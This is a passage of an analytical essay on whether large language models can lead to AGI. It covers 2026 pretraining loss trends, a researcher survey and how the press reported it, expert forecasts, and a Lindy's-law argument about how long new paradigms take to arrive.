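Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that the prediction stage can still yield improvements. This is evidence against the view that LLMs had stopped improving because good text was running out.

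It doesn't follow that OpenAI got there by making the models bigger. With the exponent reported for GPT-3, which was about 0.048, bringing the loss down from 0.90 to 0.761 by computation alone would take

(0.90 / 0.761)^(1/0.048) ≈ 33

times as much of it, in under a year. The exponent comes from a different kind of text, so this is only a rough guide, but an increase that large in one year seems unlikely unless OpenAI had been holding back. That is more or less what one commenter thinks happened. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, some of the drop is delayed scaling and some is better methods.

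Anthropic's Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4 in 2022, so four years of progress came with less than a fivefold increase in the computation used for a single training run. But Anthropic uses a great deal more computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

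The sceptics therefore seem to have been right that enlarging GPT-4 would not be enough, though partly because that claim is so narrow. De Freitas's "It's all about scale now!" turned out to be a poor description of how the progress happened. But developers found the better methods while keeping transformers and token prediction, which would be surprising if LLMs were a dead end.

### Who gets the credit

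Even with these figures, it is hard to tell what produced any particular skill. The commenter nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that each company sped up when it turned to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a more cautious account of the causes, because reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation when answering all arrived within a few months of each other. One benchmark that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers hadn't aimed their training at that kind of work.

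It is even harder to tell how much other modalities contribute to what a system can do. When Astra plays the toy piano, it reads camera images as tokens, which a text-only model couldn't do. But it also writes code, a skill it learned mostly from text and reinforcement learning, and relies on notes from its practice episodes and on software that turns its code into movement. Removing these one at a time would help show what each contributes. RoboColiseum did something similar by varying the information given to the models, and found that Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a history of earlier actions, but in only two without it. That experiment changed what the model received while it was working. To find out what image tokens contributed during training, OpenAI would have to train Astra again without them, and nobody else could do that.

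The ambiguity of "LLM" adds to the difficulty. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, uses the term for agents like Claude but notes that they now work with other modalities too. If "LLM" is used this way, the humanoid test is a success for LLMs, but it isn't evidence against the claim about text.

Laboratories have commercial reasons to disclose little. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Laboratories presumably withhold their recipes for mixing text, video and robot data for the same reason. The loss curves published in November and December don't show whether the models have got any better at predicting images, sound or movement, because OpenAI measured its models on code and Kaplan defines the measure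 as how well a model compresses text.

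## What researchers say in surveys, and what would follow if the claim is true

People who doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI often cite a survey in which 76% of AI researchers apparently agreed with them. The researchers were answering a broader question, which makes the result more relevant to the tokenisation reply than most press reports suggest. Even if the majority is right, AGI may not be far off, because somebody could find the missing method soon.

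### The AAAI survey

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" when asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% worked in corporate research. AAAI published the survey with a report by a panel of 24 researchers.

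Several news outlets reported a survey question about "current approaches" as if it were about large language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the result as doubt about scaling up large language models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also refers to language models, although the article refers to existing AI systems. Fortune (2025) ran a news agency story that used the correct wording but presented the result as support for LeCun's view of LLMs. In Digital Journal's copy of that story, by Barfield, a photo caption refers to LLMs instead of "current approaches".

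By the time of the survey, current approaches included chatbots that took in images and sound, and systems that generated video. A negative verdict on all current approaches therefore counts against the tokenisation reply too, at least for the modalities that developers were already using. A verdict on text models alone would not count against it, because the reply's supporters already propose adding other modalities. The survey is much weaker evidence about the prediction claim, the strongest of the three versions of the sceptics' case. Someone who expected AGI from a token-predicting transformer that kept learning after its release would have had to answer "unlikely", because that requires a change of method as well as scale.

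The 76% may also represent far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, or about 260 people, and 31% chose embodiment, or about 147. Nearly all the percentages for AI agents (such as 68.86%, 54.49% and 41.32%) fit a total of 167 people, and most of those for ethics and safety fit 160. If the AGI theme drew between 150 and 260 people, the sceptical majority was roughly 114 to 198 researchers. A random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance alone wouldn't turn a minority into a majority of that size. But these people chose to take part and then probably chose the topic, so they weren't a random sample.

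AAAI's members may also be more sceptical than the field as a whole, because many of them work on logic, planning and other methods that compete with neural networks. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic. It's hard to say what "50% symbolic" would mean in practice. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis combined a neural network with Lean, which is symbolic, so both sides could claim it as support. Researchers at the companies with the largest models were presumably a small part of the sample, though they have commercial reasons for optimism.

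The Decoder lists the abilities that the panel found lacking in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Tokenising more modalities would most obviously help with interaction. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the respondents hadn't seen most of the later gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding. Some would probably answer differently today, but nobody knows how many.

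### Embodiment

Among the 147 respondents who chose the embodiment theme, 75% agreed or strongly agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. AAAI warns that these respondents selected themselves. Those who agreed were about 110 people, or 23% of everyone who took the survey, and respondents who didn't choose the theme may care less about embodiment. The question was also about AI research in general, so a person could agree without thinking that AGI needs a body.

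The chapter that goes with these results goes further, arguing that text leaves out the common sense that writers assume their readers share, and that passively watching video doesn't teach an agent how to act. If so, turning video into tokens wouldn't be enough, and the tokens would have to come from the system's own actions. The navigation experiments by Tong and colleagues are evidence against the strongest form of this argument, because ordinary video improved planning once a model also had a small amount of data with recorded movements. The chapter also acknowledges that embodiment isn't strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, and finds no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents with human-level abilities.

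### Polls since then

No poll from 2026 seems to have repeated the AAAI question. Two surveys of AI researchers published that year covered other topics. *What are AI researchers worried about* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 4,260 researchers, mainly on risks and benefits. It came out in March 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024, before AAAI's report was published, so the survey can't show whether opinion has shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a view people can hold whether or not they expect LLMs to reach AGI.

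A November 2026 assessment from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI is closer to the subject, but it gives the judgement of 12 experts rather than poll results. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. This isn't fully independent confirmation of AAAI's result, because the chair, Michael Wooldridge, was also on AAAI's panel, and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI. If better algorithms explain much of the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026, the panel was right about the method, but the phase it expected had already begun.

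The best recent survey on timing is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May. The institute asked its panel when, if ever, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that can do nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top 10%, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The definition leaves out physical work, so the experts weren't putting AGI decades away because of limits in robotics.

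Any such date may be unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a tendency for forecasters to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they make the forecast, though the evidence for this is limited. The median date was 2047 in a large 2023 survey and 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, each 24 years away at the time. The two surveys used different definitions, but the match gives some reason to suspect this tendency.

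The review also reports that in 2025, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in 2026. A strict judge might not count the proof because a mathematician guided it for months, but the more doubtful quarter still looks badly wrong.

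Experts haven't been very good at picking methods either. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, ahead of artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). LLMs are more or less a combination of the last three. The respondents could still be right, since the final step to AGI might come from cognitive science, but their ranking is a reason not to treat the AAAI majority as strong evidence about what will work.

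### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Sceptics often infer that AGI is far off because LLMs are not enough to reach it. The blogger Scott Alexander disputed this inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* in May 2026. He assumed for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asked how long one would take to arrive.

His answer uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose a paradigm is T years old and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in its lifetime. If it has t years left, it has used up a fraction T/(T + t) of its life. That fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that a successor arrives within t years is

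P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(t + T)

The transformer dates from 2017, so T is 9. The chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. Alexander applies this to an advance as big as the transformer, which he thinks is the kind LeCun has in mind. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He concludes that AGI could still arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about when people who think LLMs will be enough expect it.

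That comparison is a bit unfair, because it sets the early end of one forecast against what seems to be the middle of the other. By the same formula, there is a 75% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than three years. But his main point doesn't depend on the comparison. A one in four chance within five years is enough to worry about, and a person can consistently doubt that LLMs can scale to AGI and still expect AGI fairly soon. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs and was probably five to ten years away.

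The result depends heavily on which advance starts the clock. The dates below are Alexander's.

| Needed: an advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
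| The multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Choosing a different row matters far more than moving a date by a couple of years, and Lindy's law doesn't help with that choice. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs something as new as multi-layer networks were in 1967 can use the same formula to get a 25% chance within 20 years. Alexander doesn't go back that far because the brain is itself a neural network, so he thinks AGI will very likely use one. That seems right, but AGI could use neural networks and still need another equally important idea.

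A cruder method gives similar figures for the transformer row. Alexander's list has four advances at least as big as the transformer since about 1950, or one every 19 years. At a constant rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3/19), or 15%. Using only the period since 2010, which had two in 16 years, raises the chance to 31%. So 25% is a reasonable guess for an advance of that size, though four events are too few for a precise estimate.

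The law can also be badly off in a particular case. In 1975, when the multi-layer network was eight years old, the law would have given even odds of a successor by 1983. The next entry on Alexander's list is from 2010. The formula allows a 19% chance of a wait that long, so this doesn't refute the law, but it shows that the actual wait can be much longer than the median.

It isn't clear what counts as a paradigm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the current one as training large transformers on human data, then tuning them, then freezing their parameters. It treats research topics with large communities working on frontier-scale models as "evolutions" of this paradigm, and expects human-level AGI to require some of them. On that view, much of what sceptics call a missing paradigm could be research already under way, which would shorten the wait for AGI. The paper considers true paradigm shifts,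 such as completely new architectures, nearly impossible to forecast, and that would include forecasts based on Lindy's law.

### Whether one advance would be enough

Alexander's calculation gives the waiting time for the next big advance. It gives the waiting time for AGI only if that advance is the only one missing. Sceptics can answer that several problems remain unsolved, such as continual learning, causal reasoning and long-term planning, and that each may need its own advance. If k advances are necessary and their waiting times are independent, the chance of having all of them within t years is (t/(t + 9))ᵏ.

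| Advances needed | Chance of all within 3 years | Chance of all within 10 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 53% | 9 years |
| 2 | 6% | 28% | 22 years |
| 3 | 2% | 15% | 35 years |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4% | 61 years |

If two or three pieces are missing, the even-odds date is close to or later than the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050. A sceptic could also count from when the problem was identified instead of from when the paradigm began. Researchers have known since 1989 that neural networks tend to forget old tasks as they learn new ones. If we count those 37 years without a full solution, the chance of one within the next three years is 7.5%.

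This is probably the best reply to Alexander, but it depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Before the transformer, translation, summarising and answering questions were largely separate fields with their own methods, and one architecture took over all three. Training models to reason at length then improved their results in mathematics, coding and ARC puzzles together. If continual learning and long-term planning have a common solution, the first row of the table may be closer to the truth than the third, though nobody can reliably count the missing advances before finding them.

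Alexander also anticipates the objection that later discoveries are harder because researchers have already made the easy ones. He replies that growing numbers of researchers have usually cancelled this out, and that AI itself will now speed up the search, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. AI already does a large share of the research at the leading laboratories, which makes his reply more plausible than it would have been a few years ago, but it is less convincing if nearly all of those researchers are improving LLMs. Alexander thinks laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, though he expects them to try existing proposals within months of progress stalling.

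The other objection is that new ideas take time to become useful, as when ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander answers that most of those years went into scaling up, and that the computers now exist. They do, but a successor that learned from physical interaction would also need far more robot data than anyone seems to have collected, and data centres can't speed up a real robot's attempts to fold a shirt. Simulation would help to the extent that it is accurate. The delay would be short if AGI means solving problems on paper, but could be much longer if it includes the physical skills that LeCun has in mind.
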